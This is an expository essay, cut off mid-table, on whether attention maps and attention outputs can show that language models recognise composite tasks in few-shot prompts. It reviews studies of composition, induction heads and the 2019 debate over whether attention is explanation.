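# Attention maps as evidence that language models recognise composite tasks in their prompts

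## Composite-task prompts, attention, and what recognising a composition means

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. If a prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, the model can often do the same task on new inputs. In composition, which is harder, the prompt demonstrates two operations separately and the new input calls for both. Many models have failed at this, and some researchers have looked for the reason in attention, the mechanism that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. An attention map is a table or picture of how heavily each token draws on each earlier token. Researchers disagree about whether such a map can show that a model has recognised or missed a combined task.

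### One prompt

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, give the following example.

| Input | Output | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| `* Dry Lie` | Wet Stand | opposition: each word gives way to its opposite |
| `Sad Less #` | Less Sad | swap: the two words change places |
| `* Eager Proud #` | Humble Listless | both |
| `* Rich Humble #` | left for the model | both |

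The first three lines are demonstrations (worked input-output examples). Opposition and swap are simple tasks because each applies one operation. The line with both marks demonstrates a composite task, which applies both operations to the same input. The unanswered line at the end is the query.

The right answer is "Proud Poor". Rich becomes Poor, Humble becomes Proud, and the two words then change places. The order of the steps doesn't matter here, since swapping first gives "Humble Rich", whose opposites are also "Proud Poor". A model that only applied opposition would answer "Poor Proud", and one that only swapped would answer "Humble Rich". A wrong answer can therefore show which operation was left out, and Liu and colleagues report that applying only one operation is a common error. Their prompts are longer than this example, with up to 30 demonstrations of each simple task and up to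 ten of the composite task, all in shuffled order.

Picking up a task from the prompt in this way is called in-context learning. The model's parameters stay fixed, and only the prompt changes. The term can also mean a model's general tendency to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, a use that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) distinguish from the first in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The experiments on composition concern the first use, learning a specific task from a handful of demonstrations.

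Using an asterisk and a hash sign instead of plain English forces the model to work out the task from the demonstrations. The models tested can already give the opposite of "dry" when asked in words, but they cannot predict that an asterisk stands for that request. The example comes from a test suite that Xu, Shi and Liang (2024) built for *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* They chose an artificial syntax because a model might otherwise have met the same tasks in its training data, though they concede that nobody can rule this out, only make it unlikely.

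"Learned from demonstrations alone" does not quite describe the 2024 results, because Xu and colleagues also put a written instruction before the demonstrations, explaining what the marks mean. In the sample instruction they print, the asterisk means swapping and the hash sign means capitalising, but the example it is meant to accompany uses the asterisk for capitalising and brackets for swapping. They found that such instructions helped the open models little, so the mismatch may not have mattered much.

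### The 2024 test suite

Xu and colleagues used eight simple tasks, including capitalising a word, swapping two words, putting a verb in the past tense, giving a word's opposite and adding one to a number. They combined these in two ways. Composition by parts applies each operation to its own piece of the input, so that `684 cat` becomes `685 CAT`. Composition by steps applies one operation to the result of another, so that `( * bell * ford )` becomes `FORD BELL`. Each prompt contained ten demonstrations. They tested nine open models from the Mistral, Llama 1 and Llama 2 families, ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

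In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues prompted models with demonstrations of only the two simple tasks, followed by a composite query. For comparison, they ran the same queries with composite demonstrations. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the nine models.

| Composite task | How the operations combine | Simple demonstrations only | Composite demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
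| Capitalise + add one | by parts | 57–99% | 98–100% |
| Past tense + add one | by parts | 14–80% | 95–100% |
| Capitalise + swap | by steps | 0–42% | 66–100% |
| Capitalise + sum of two numbers | by steps | 2–44% | 9–100% |
| Swap + past tense | by steps | 0–62% | 86–98% |
| Swap + opposite | by steps | 0% | 0–37% |
| Remainder + sum plus one | by steps | 0–5% | 4–13% |

Composition mostly succeeded when the operations acted on separate parts of the input and mostly failed when they had to act in sequence. The paper is known for this finding, and the table supports it, with exceptions. One Llama 1 model scored only 14% on a task whose operations acted on separate parts. On swap plus past tense, the smallest Llama 1 model scored 57% and the largest 5%. Nobody has a good explanation for this, though Xu and colleagues attribute the largest model's poor results to some unknown bias from its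 training.

The models did worst on swap plus opposite, the task in the worked prompt. All nine scored zero, although they swapped words perfectly and found the expected opposite for 51 to 68% of single words. Exact-match scoring is strict for this task, since "Eager" could reasonably become "Apathetic" as well as "Listless". The difficulty with opposites does limit the composite score, but a limit somewhere around 60% cannot explain a score of zero.

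Xu and colleagues propose an explanation based on how a model stores its input. The model can handle two operations without one disturbing the other if they depend on different features of the input, but the information mixes when they depend on the same features. They prove a version of this for a very small network with a single simplified attention layer, so the proof only suggests what may happen in real models.

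The models behind these results are now old, and even within the 2024 paper, the then-new Llama 3 did better. On capitalise plus swap, with simple demonstrations only, its 8-billion-parameter version scored 52% and its 70-billion version 72%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's general claim that larger models do not help on sequential tasks. Liu and colleagues tested twelve open models on nine composite tasks built from the same simple ones, mixing simple and composite demonstrations in one prompt. They say that they did not include the most powerful systems.

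The line of work has since grown. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), for instance, has 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones, each a chain of known simple operations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) moves from prompts to training that rewards a model for correct solutions.

### How attention works

Every token in the prompt has a vector, a long list of numbers that starts out as a code for the token itself. The network then applies a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. A token's vector is therefore a running total of its original code and what each layer has added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. A typical layer has two parts. One works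 on each token's vector separately. The other, attention, is the only part that moves information between tokens.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the form of attention that language models use. An attention head computes three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value, from each token's running vector. The head compares the current token's query with each token's key, and when they match, it copies that token's value. This query is unrelated to the query at the end of a prompt.

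To update the current token, the head takes the dot product of its query vector q with the key vector k of every token up to and including itself; later tokens are off limits. It divides each product by the square root of d, the length of the key vectors, which keeps the numbers from growing too large. A function called softmax then turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one:

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ / √d)

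The share aⱼ is the attention weight on token j. The head's output is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

Suppose the prompt contains only the tokens "Rich", "Humble" and "#", and the current token is "#", with query vector (2, 0, 2, 0). The key vectors have four entries, so each dot product is divided by 2. All the vectors here are made up.

| Token | Key vector | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
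|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0) |
| Humble | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.98) |
| # | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) | (0.09, 0.09) |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. Adding the last column gives the output, (0.76, 1.07). An attention map of this head would show the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a reader would conclude that "#" draws mainly on "Rich". Yet "Humble" contributes more to the output, because its value vector is longer. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues sometimes plot the weights multiplied by the lengths of the value vectors, to show how much each token contributes. If the value vector of "Humble" were (0, −4), the output would change to (0.76, −0.89), but the map would stay the same.

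A layer runs many heads in parallel, and each computes query, key and value vectors in its own way. The original model of Vaswani and colleagues had eight heads per layer and six layers in the part that generates text; GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer work independently, each adding its output to the running vector. They also show that which tokens a head reads from is separate from what it copies, as the example with the changed value vector illustrates. A study of attention can therefore look at the weights or at the attention output, and the two may lead to different conclusions.

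### Induction heads

Induction heads are an especially well understood type of attention head, and they matter here because they learn from the prompt. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. In a text that contains "A B" and later "A" again, it raises the probability of "B". Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier match, and its output must make that token more likely to come next.

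Copying B after the second A takes two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that nothing in B's initial vector connects it with A. So a head in an earlier layer first adds information about the preceding token to each token's running vector, which leaves a trace of A in B's vector. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A computes a query vector that matches this trace, whatever token B is, so the head places its weight on B and copies it.

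*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) shows an attention map for one head of GPT-2 small on a sequence that occurs twice. During the first pass, the head has no earlier copy to match and puts most of its attention on the first token. During the second pass, each token attends to the token that followed its earlier copy, which produces a clear diagonal stripe on the map.

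Literal copying would help a model only a little with the worked prompt. After the closing "#" of the query, an induction head could match an earlier "#" and copy the "output" that followed it, which would help the model keep to the format. But the words that follow "output:" in the prompt are "Wet", "Less" and "Humble". None of these should begin the answer, which needs "Poor", a word that does not occur in the prompt. The model needs a looser kind of copying, in which it matches the query to similar cases and repeats what happened to the words there.

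Olsson and colleagues propose that induction-type heads work in this looser way and account for most in-context learning. Their evidence is strong for small attention-only models, where removing the induction heads sharply reduces in-context learning, but mainly correlational for large ones. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) find a separate set of heads that copy whole words or their meanings, and attribute tasks such as translating single words to these heads. When they removed the heads that copy token by token, models paraphrased text instead of repeating it exactly. Replacing a word with its opposite is more like translation than verbatim repetition, so the meaning-level heads are perhaps more likely to be involved, though none of these papers tests that.

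In the worked prompt, the hash sign appears in both the swap and composite demonstrations, and the asterisk appears in both the opposition and composite demonstrations. A head that simply attends to earlier copies of either mark will therefore place weight on simple and composite demonstrations alike, whether or not the model has recognised how the tasks combine.

### Three senses of recognising a composition

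To recognise the composition in `* Rich Humble #`, a model has to distinguish it from a simple-task query and relate each simple task to its step. A model could answer correctly without doing the second. It could learn from the composite demonstrations that the two marks together mean "give the opposites in reverse order", treat this as a single new operation, and never connect it with the demonstrations of opposition and swap. Xu and colleagues similarly say that the composite demonstrations in their comparison condition turn the composite task into another simple one.

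The word "recognise" is also ambiguous, and much of the disagreement about attention maps comes from this ambiguity. In the behavioural sense, a model recognises the composition if it answers "Proud Poor" to this query and also answers many similar queries correctly, including simple ones. Recognition in this sense predicts very little about attention. A model that had learned the composite task as a single new operation might draw almost entirely on the composite demonstrations, while one that assembled the answer from its parts could benefit from drawing on all three groups, and both would score well. A wrong answer also leaves the internal process uncertain, since a model may have prepared to do both operations and then picked the wrong opposite for "Humble".

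In the representational sense, a model recognises the composition if its internal vectors encode whether the query is simple or composite. A researcher could check this by training a small classifier, known as a probe, to predict the query type from the vectors. Some vectors are bound to differ because the query `* Rich Humble #` contains a token that `* Rich Humble` lacks, but this is recognition only in a weak sense. A probe would be more interesting after "output:", where the answer begins. The text at that position is the same in both cases, and only attention can bring in information about the marks.

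So this sense does predict that if the distinction is present there, at least one head in some layer must have produced a different output for the two queries. The head's attention weights may still have been the same, because the same weights applied to different value vectors give different outputs. The difference also need not appear in the particular layer a researcher picks, or in the total weight on each group of demonstrations.

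The causal sense is stronger because it requires the model to use the distinction to produce its answer. Testing this requires an intervention, which means changing something inside the model and observing the effect on its output. For example, one could run the model on `* Rich Humble`, save part of its internal vectors, and insert that part while the model processes `* Rich Humble #`. If that part carries the information that a swap is due, and the model relies on it, the answer should change from "Proud Poor" to "Poor Proud". If the model recognises the composition in this sense, altering or removing some heads should affect its answer. Those heads may not stand out on an attention map, and a head with a striking pattern of weights may be dispensable.

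Recognition in the causal sense implies recognition in the representational sense, because a model can only use a distinction that its vectors encode. The reverse does not hold, since a vector can encode information that does not affect the answer. Correct behaviour on both simple and composite queries shows that the model uses some difference between them, but that difference could be as crude as "two marks instead of one", with no link from each mark to its own step.

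When Liu and colleagues write that models do not recognise the composition, they use "recognise" in more than one of these senses. The wrong answers are evidence about behaviour. Liu and colleagues also infer from similar attention on simple and composite queries that the model cannot tell them apart, which is a claim about what information its vectors contain.

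## The case that attention shows models missing the composition

Liu and colleagues draw that inference from Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They compare its attention output for simple and composite queries, and they average the attention weight from the query's tokens to each group of demonstrations. Either result would be weak evidence alone, so the case depends on how well both fit the wrong answers that many models give. It also depends on a second composite task, which Mistral-7B solves with a different-looking attention output.

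### Comparing attention outputs

For the comparison, Liu and colleagues use the same demonstrations in every prompt, with ten of opposition, ten of swap and five of both together. The 200 prompts differ only in the final query, which is composite in 100 and simple in the other 100. For each prompt, they extract the attention output separately from layers 15, 17 and 19 of the model's 32 layers.

They compare the vectors by cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors u and v point the same way, whatever their lengths:

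cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The value is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Comparing every query with every other gives a 200-by-200 similarity matrix. Excluding self-comparisons, it covers 4,950 pairs of composite queries, 4,950 pairs of simple queries and 10,000 mixed pairs. If attention at that layer responds differently to the two kinds of query, the mixed pairs should be less similar than the rest, and a heat map of the matrix should show two blocks of high similarity.

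No such blocks appear for opposition plus swap. Similarities are high throughout, and Liu and colleagues find that mixed pairs are about as similar as pairs of the same kind. They take this to suggest that the model cannot distinguish simple from composite tasks.

The matrix compares attention outputs, not attention weights. Liu and colleagues often call these output vectors "attentions", so a reader could mistake the matrix for a comparison of attention maps. Outputs can differ even when the weights are identical, as in the previous section's made-up example, where two such outputs have a cosine similarity of about −0.25. Using outputs helps the argument, because a difference in either the weights or the content that the heads read could have separated the two kinds of query. But Liu and colleagues do not specify which token's vector they use. This matters because, as the previous section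 explained, a difference at the marks themselves would mean less than a difference after "output:".

*How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) is a precedent for this method. Hong and colleagues trained a small model with three attention layers on logic puzzles, which it solved perfectly. Each puzzle lists some rules ("K implies D") and facts, and asks whether one letter is true. The rules form two chains. One ends in an "and" or an "or", and the other is a plain sequence. The letter in the question determines which chain matters. Hong and colleagues took the output of the second attention layer at that letter for 100 puzzles about each chain. The output vectors for puzzles about the same chain pointed in similar directions, while those for puzzles about different chains had negative cosine similarities.

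They then checked that the model used this difference. When they subtracted the average vector for the plain chain from the layer's output, the model began its answer as if the question had been about the other chain. So the matrix can reveal a distinction that a model relies on, at least in a tiny model trained only on these puzzles.

Hong and colleagues also searched Mistral-7B for the heads it needs to solve a shorter version of the puzzle, and found one each in layers 15, 17 and 19, among others. This may well be why Liu and colleagues chose these layers, though they give no reason. Their slides for a workshop at the University of Hong Kong list layers 12, 15 and 18 for the same comparison, so either they ran it on both sets of layers or one of the labels is wrong.

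### A composite task that the model solves

Liu and colleagues address the possibility that similarity is high everywhere only because the measure is too coarse to detect anything in a model of this size. They repeat the comparison with opposition plus past tense, a task that would turn "grow" into "shrank" and on which accuracy is high. The similarity between simple and composite queries is clearly lower on this task than on opposition plus swap, and the heat maps show different patterns for the two kinds of query. They conclude that a model has to distinguish the two kinds of query to reach high accuracy, and that it fails on opposition plus swap because it doesn't distinguish them.

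This is the best evidence in the attention part of their study, because the result changes with the model's success while the model, the layers and the measure stay the same. Both tasks include opposition, so the presence of that operation cannot explain the different results. The contrast is also fairer because opposition and past tense act on the same word, unlike the easy combinations in which each operation has its own piece of the input.

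The comparison still covers only two tasks, which differ in their marks and the kinds of words they use as well as in accuracy. Any of these differences could affect the similarities. There would be much stronger evidence of a link between similarity and accuracy if the mixed pairs became steadily less similar as accuracy rose across all nine composite tasks and twelve models. Liu and colleagues also present the matrices only as heat maps with verbal descriptions, without average similarities or a statistical test.

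The fixed set of demonstrations is another weakness. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy on opposition plus swap varies drastically with the order of the demonstrations, and they show this on two models, including Mistral-7B. They therefore average over four random orders in their accuracy experiments. The similarity matrix comes from one fixed context, so a different order might have produced a different picture. The matrix also has 100 composite queries, although the accuracy experiments could draw on only 78 test prompts for opposition plus past tense. Some queries may be repeats, but the few identical pairs would hardly change a matrix of this size.

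### Average attention to each group

The other measurement does use attention weights. Liu and colleagues divide the prompt's tokens into four groups: the demonstrations of each simple task, the composite demonstrations, and the query. They then compute the average weight that a query token gives to a token in each group of demonstrations. If Q is the set of query tokens, G the set of tokens in one group, and aᵢⱼ the weight that token i gives to token j, this group-average attention is

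A(G) = (1 / (|Q| |G|)) Σᵢ∈Q Σⱼ∈G aᵢⱼ

where |Q| and |G| are the numbers of tokens. They report it for layers 12, 15 and 18 of Mistral-7B on a few composite tasks, and find averages of the same order for all three groups.

Liu and colleagues describe the averages in two ways. In the summary of their results, they write that models pay "roughly equal attention" to simple and composite demonstrations. In the section that presents the measurement, they say that the composite demonstrations receive more attention, though of roughly the same order. The second description is more careful and less striking, since two averages can be of the same order when one is three times the other.

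Because the formula divides by the number of tokens in the group, it removes the effect of group size. Suppose the prompt again has ten demonstrations of each simple task and five composite ones, all about equally long. If the averages were equal, the 20 simple demonstrations would together receive four times the weight of the five composite ones. The model would then be taking most of its information from demonstrations that each show only one operation, which fits the claim that simple demonstrations act as noise.

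But a model that assembles its answer from the two operations would also be expected to attend to the simple demonstrations, as discussed in the previous section, so the averages are compatible with both success and failure. Liu and colleagues concede that the observation alone "does not rule out the possibility that the model makes clever use" of the groups in different ways, and they consider this unlikely only because of their other experiments. In the main text, they infer only that models probably use both kinds of demonstration. In the appendix, they combine the averages with the other results and suggest that the model may be unable to allocate its attention properly.

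### Reading a prompt's structure from attention maps

Before Liu and colleagues, *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (Hahn and Goyal, 2023) treated attention as a sign of whether a model has worked out how a prompt is built, and reported a positive result. Hahn and Goyal trained small models on artificial documents generated by short programs, so they knew which line of a program had produced each token. They then looked closely at a 21-million-parameter model with three layers of two heads each.

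Hahn and Goyal mapped the model's attention on a prompt in which every example lists an input, an intermediate result, a final answer and a separator. In the first two layers, the heads attend mainly to recent tokens. In the third layer, one head attends to earlier tokens that have the same position in their example as the next token has in its own. When a separator is due next, for instance, the head attends to earlier separators. The pattern became more diffuse but persisted when Hahn and Goyal removed the separators, so the head does not depend on a recurring symbol to track position. Across 300 training documents, this head was best described as attending to tokens produced by the same program line as the next token.

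Hahn and Goyal also tested whether the pattern was useful. They blocked the third-layer heads from attending to any position that did not correspond to the next token, which in effect gave the model the correct structure. Its predictions improved, especially in short prompts, but the same change in the lower layers made them worse. Probes on the second layer's vectors could recover which functions connected neighbouring tokens. Hahn and Goyal think the lower layers identify the structure and the top layer uses it to find matching cases.

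Hahn and Goyal's result shows what attention can look like in a model that has recognised how its prompt is structured. For a composite query, one might expect some heads to favour the composite demonstrations, or to read the opposition demonstrations for one step and the swap demonstrations for the other. But Hahn and Goyal found a pattern and checked it against documents whose structure they knew, while Liu and colleagues reason from the absence of a pattern. Liu and colleagues' inference works only if recognition would have shown up in the layers they chose and in measures that sum over many heads and tokens.

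### Answers that follow the number of demonstrations

If models recognised the composition, extra demonstrations of opposition and swap should improve their accuracy on composite queries, or at least not reduce it. Liu and colleagues find that these demonstrations usually reduce it. Averaged over all nine tasks and all numbers of composite demonstrations, Llama-13B's accuracy on composite queries falls by 7.5 points as the demonstrations of each simple task increase from 2 to 30. Most of the twelve models show a similar decline, but more composite demonstrations raise accuracy.

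Even the models that seem to be exceptions lose accuracy on some tasks. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model seems almost unaffected, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the easier tasks, where its accuracy has already levelled off, but it does decline on some others. Larger models such as Llama-2-70B score so well on many tasks, once they have enough composite demonstrations, that adding simple ones changes little, but they still lose substantial accuracy on opposition plus swap.

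Extra composite demonstrations also lower accuracy on simple queries. If a model only had trouble carrying out two operations in a row, there would be no obvious reason for this drop. A model that confuses the two kinds of demonstration would make errors on both simple and composite queries.

In their workshop slides, Liu and colleagues also check the simple tasks separately. Without demonstrations, models score close to zero on simple queries, which confirms that they cannot guess what the marks mean. With demonstrations, the slides report, they solve simple queries easily. That seems overstated for opposition, since the models of Xu and colleagues often missed the expected opposite. Still, the models can evidently learn the operations from the prompt, and the extra difficulty arises when they have to combine them.

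Chen, Pan and colleagues had earlier found, in *Skills-in-Context*, that it was crucial to demonstrate basic skills and their compositions together in one prompt. This may not contradict Liu and colleagues' results, because the composite examples in *Skills-in-Context* explicitly show how the basic skills are used. Liu and colleagues' composite demonstrations give only the input and the final output, so the model has to infer that `* Eager Proud #` is related to the demonstrations of opposition and swap. If this difference explains the results, simple demonstrations are harmful when the prompt doesn't state their connection with the composite task, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' diagnosis.

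For the task that combines opposition and swap, Liu and colleagues count how many answers apply both operations, only opposition, or only swap. When they add opposition demonstrations while keeping ten swap and five composite demonstrations, more answers apply only opposition, and fewer apply only swap or both operations. The same trend appears when they leave out the swap demonstrations. When they add composite demonstrations instead, more answers apply both operations and fewer apply only one.

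Liu and colleagues propose that the model matches a composite query to demonstrations from one of the groups, with probability proportional to the group's size, and then performs that group's task. The following table shows what this would mean for the experiment above.

| Opposition demonstrations | Both operations | Opposition only | Swap only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 12% | 59% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
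| 30 | 11% | 67% | 22% |

The observed changes go in the directions the table predicts, but the proportions cannot hold in general. With 30 demonstrations of each simple task and two composite ones, proportional matching would pick a composite demonstration 2 times in 62, or about 3% of the time. Yet the twelve models average between 33 and 81% on composite queries in this setting. The average includes tasks whose operations act on separate parts of the input, which models can often solve from simple demonstrations alone, so it is weaker evidence about opposition plus swap. But it shows that models often apply both operations even when simple demonstrations vastly outnumber composite ones. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that each group of demonstrations biases answers towards its own task and that this effect grows with the size of the group.

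The attention measurements offer a possible explanation for the answers. If attention writes nearly the same thing for `* Rich Humble` and `* Rich Humble #`, the later layers have little information indicating that the second query also needs a swap. A model could then understandably answer "Poor Proud" to both, and the numbers of demonstrations would influence its answer, as they appear to do. The answers alone do not establish this explanation, since a model could distinguish the queries and still fail to carry out the second operation. The similarity matrix suggests a failure to distinguish them, but it comes from only one of the twelve models.

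### An error bound for learners that treat all demonstrations alike

Liu and colleagues also prove that confusing the groups would hurt performance. Their Proposition 2 concerns an abstract learner that receives numbered sets of examples. Set 0 contains examples of the composite task, and sets 1 to T contain examples of the T simple tasks that make it up. The learner produces a single rule for answering queries from these sets.

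The proposition assumes two things about the learner. First, the learner treats all sets alike, meaning that renumbering the sets does not change the rule it produces (or, if it makes random choices, the probabilities of the possible rules). Second, it concentrates on set 0, meaning that its expected error on the task in that position is no higher than on any other task. Take T simple operations, any two of which give different answers on at least a share Δ of inputs. The proposition states that for some choice of tasks, the learner's expected error on the composite task is at least a constant times Δ. Collecting more examples does not remove this error.

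An example with two operations, opposition and swap, shows why. The input omits their marks, so it is just "Rich Humble". The learner's expected errors are e₁ on opposition, e₂ on swap and e₀ on the composite task.

1. Opposition requires "Poor Proud" and swap requires "Humble Rich". A single answer cannot be both, so wherever the two operations disagree, the learner is wrong about at least one of them. Hence e₁ + e₂ ≥ Δ.
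2. Since e₀ cannot be negative, the average of the three errors is at least (e₁ + e₂)/3, and therefore at least Δ/3.
3. Now put the opposition examples in position 0. The learner should then do at least as well on opposition as on the composite task. But renumbering the sets does not change its rule, so this must have been true all along, and e₁ ≤ e₀. The same reasoning gives e₂ ≤ e₀.
4. No error is larger than e₀, so e₀ is at least as large as the average. Hence e₀ ≥ Δ/3.

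Opposition and swap give different answers for nearly every pair of words, so Δ is close to 1. A learner of this kind would therefore get at least about a third of the composite queries wrong.

For general T, the proof of Liu and colleagues arrives at (T − 1)Δ/(T + 1), but it seems to count pairs twice. It replaces T times the sum of the simple-task errors with the sum of eᵢ + eⱼ over all choices of i and j, which is really 2T times that sum. To count correctly, add up eᵢ + eⱼ ≥ Δ over the T(T − 1)/2 different pairs. Each error occurs in T − 1 of them, so the simple-task errors add up to at least TΔ/2. Dividing by the T + 1 tasks gives

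e₀ ≥ TΔ / (2(T + 1))

For two operations, both formulas give Δ/3. For three, the printed formula gives Δ/2 and the corrected one gives 3Δ/8. For long chains, they approach Δ and Δ/2 respectively. The proposition is only that the error is of the order of Δ, so the mistake does not affect it. A shorter argument gives a better constant. Since e₁ and e₂ are both at most e₀ and add up to at least Δ, e₀ must be at least Δ/2 for two or more operations.

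A real language model need not satisfy the assumption that all sets count alike. The prompt doesn't number its sets, so the marks are the natural candidate for identifying them, with both marks together identifying the composite set. A model that treated all sets alike would then answer `* Rich Humble #` the same way even if the demonstrations with both marks showed only opposition and those with only an asterisk showed the composite task. A model that uses the marks at all would not do this, and Liu and colleagues themselves find that models match queries to demonstrations largely by their marks.

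One could instead count the marks as part of the input. In a shuffled prompt, only the marks show which set a demonstration came from, so the model would satisfy the assumption automatically. But the first step of the proof would then fail, because `* Rich Humble` and `Rich Humble #` would be different inputs, and the single rule of doing whatever the marks indicate could answer both of them and the composite query correctly. On either reading, the bound applies only to the extent that the model fails to detect the marks or tell them apart.

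## The case that attention weights alone cannot show it

People draw two kinds of conclusion from attention weights. When a model puts most of its weight on a few tokens, they conclude that it used those tokens. When the weights look alike for two kinds of input, they conclude that the model cannot tell the inputs apart. Most published criticism of attention maps concerns the first kind of conclusion. The claim that a model has failed to recognise a composite task depends on the second, which needs more evidence.

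### Large weights on short vectors

As the example with "Rich" and "Humble" showed, a head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, and the attention map leaves that vector out. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measures how much this omission matters in trained models. It calculates a token's contribution by multiplying the length of its value vector by its weight, much as Elhage and colleagues do.

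Take a head that reads only two tokens, a colon and the word "Humble". The numbers are made up.

| Token | Weight | Value vector | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| : | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | 0.09 |
| Humble | 0.1 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.3) | 0.30 |

The map puts nine tenths of the attention on the colon, yet "Humble" contributes more than three times as much as the colon does. But if the later layers compute the answer from the first number alone, removing the contribution of "Humble" would not change the answer. Measuring the lengths of contributions therefore solves only part of the problem, because the rest of the network determines whether a contribution matters.

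Kobayashi and colleagues applied their measure to BERT, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads that predicts missing words. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put large weights on the separator tokens that mark the ends of paragraphs, and that changing these weights did not affect the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explain this by showing that the separators have short vectors, and that the more weight a head gives to a separator, the shorter the vector tends to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation is −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. Weights are therefore most misleading for separators and punctuation, and less so for ordinary words.

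They also trained a German-to-English translation model and compared its attention with known word alignments. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest weight or the one with the longest contribution. In the best layer, using contributions instead of weights lowered the alignment error rate from 29.8 to 25.0. But the choice of layer mattered far more, since the average error over all layers was 68.5 with weights and 60.4 with contributions. An analysis of only a few layers can easily miss a relation that is clear in another layer.

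Demonstrations of opposition and swap contain many recurring tokens, such as the marks and the words "input:" and "output:". If Mistral-7B attends heavily to some of them with little effect on its output, as BERT does with separators, the group averages of Liu and colleagues include weights that contribute little. The averages could then be equal even though the groups contribute differently, or could differ by more than the contributions do.

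### The debate of 2019

The best-known dispute about attention maps concerns older networks that classify texts. A recurrent part processes the text word by word and updates a running memory. A single attention layer then averages the memory states, and a final layer turns the average into a label. Since there is only one set of weights for the whole text, applied just before the final layer, the words with the most weight looked like the reasons for the label.

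Jain and Wallace challenged this reading in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) summarises and criticises their study. Using eight classification datasets and two question-answering tasks, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, namely how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word and how much it changes when the word is left out. These two measures agreed well with each other but not with attention. Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention weights of trained networks, or searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, and often found that the predictions barely changed. For one film review that praised "brilliant and moving performances", their search put all the weight on one arbitrary token, and the network still rated the review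 positive with a score above 0.998.

Different attention weights that give the same score are easy to find. An average review in this dataset has 179 tokens. If token j has attention weight aⱼ and pushes the score towards positive or negative by sⱼ per unit of weight, the score is Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ. Fixing the score and requiring the weights to add up to one imposes two equations on the 179 weights. This leaves 177 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the score, as long as none becomes negative.

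Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding standard, asking only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the decision. They trained 24 classifiers to predict question topics and film, product and business ratings, with five or ten possible labels. To test a vector, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights, and checked whether the label changed.

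Some of these classifiers compute attention over sentences, usually ten or fewer per document. In 8 to 12% of documents, depending on the dataset, removing the sentence with the most weight changed the label while removing a random one did not. The reverse happened in only 1 to 3%, so the weights give some information about which sentences matter. But in 84 to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the label, probably because several sentences supported the same label.

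Serrano and Smith then removed vectors one after another until the label changed. Removing them from the largest attention weight down changed the label sooner than a random order, but often later than following the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would affect the decision. Sixteen of the classifiers mix information between neighbouring words, or across the whole text, before the attention layer. In each of these, the gradient order changed the label sooner on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In the eight classifiers without such mixing, attention generally did as well as the gradient or better.

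Serrano and Smith suggest that the recurrent part spreads the evidence from a few words across the vectors of many others, so the weight on a vector no longer shows which word mattered. The same problem arises in a language model, where every layer mixes information between tokens. By layer 15, the vector of a word in an opposition demonstration may hold information from composite demonstrations earlier in the prompt, so a head that reads this word may not be relying on the opposition demonstration.

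### The reply and what survived

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the network that produces them. Jain and Wallace's search found new weights separately for each text, but nobody had shown that a trained network would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide one explanation among several, so finding alternatives does not make that explanation false.

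They ran four tests on the binary classification tasks. They retrained the networks with uniform attention, which gives every token the same weight. They trained eight networks from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway. They used fixed attention weights to guide a much simpler network, which processes each word without seeing its neighbours. And they trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention, by minimising

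TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

Here TVD measures the distance between the new and original networks' predictions, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ determines how much the difference in attention counts.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. The last three columns are for the simple network.

| Task | Learned attention | Uniform attention | Guided by uniform weights | Guided by original weights | Guided by imitator's weights |
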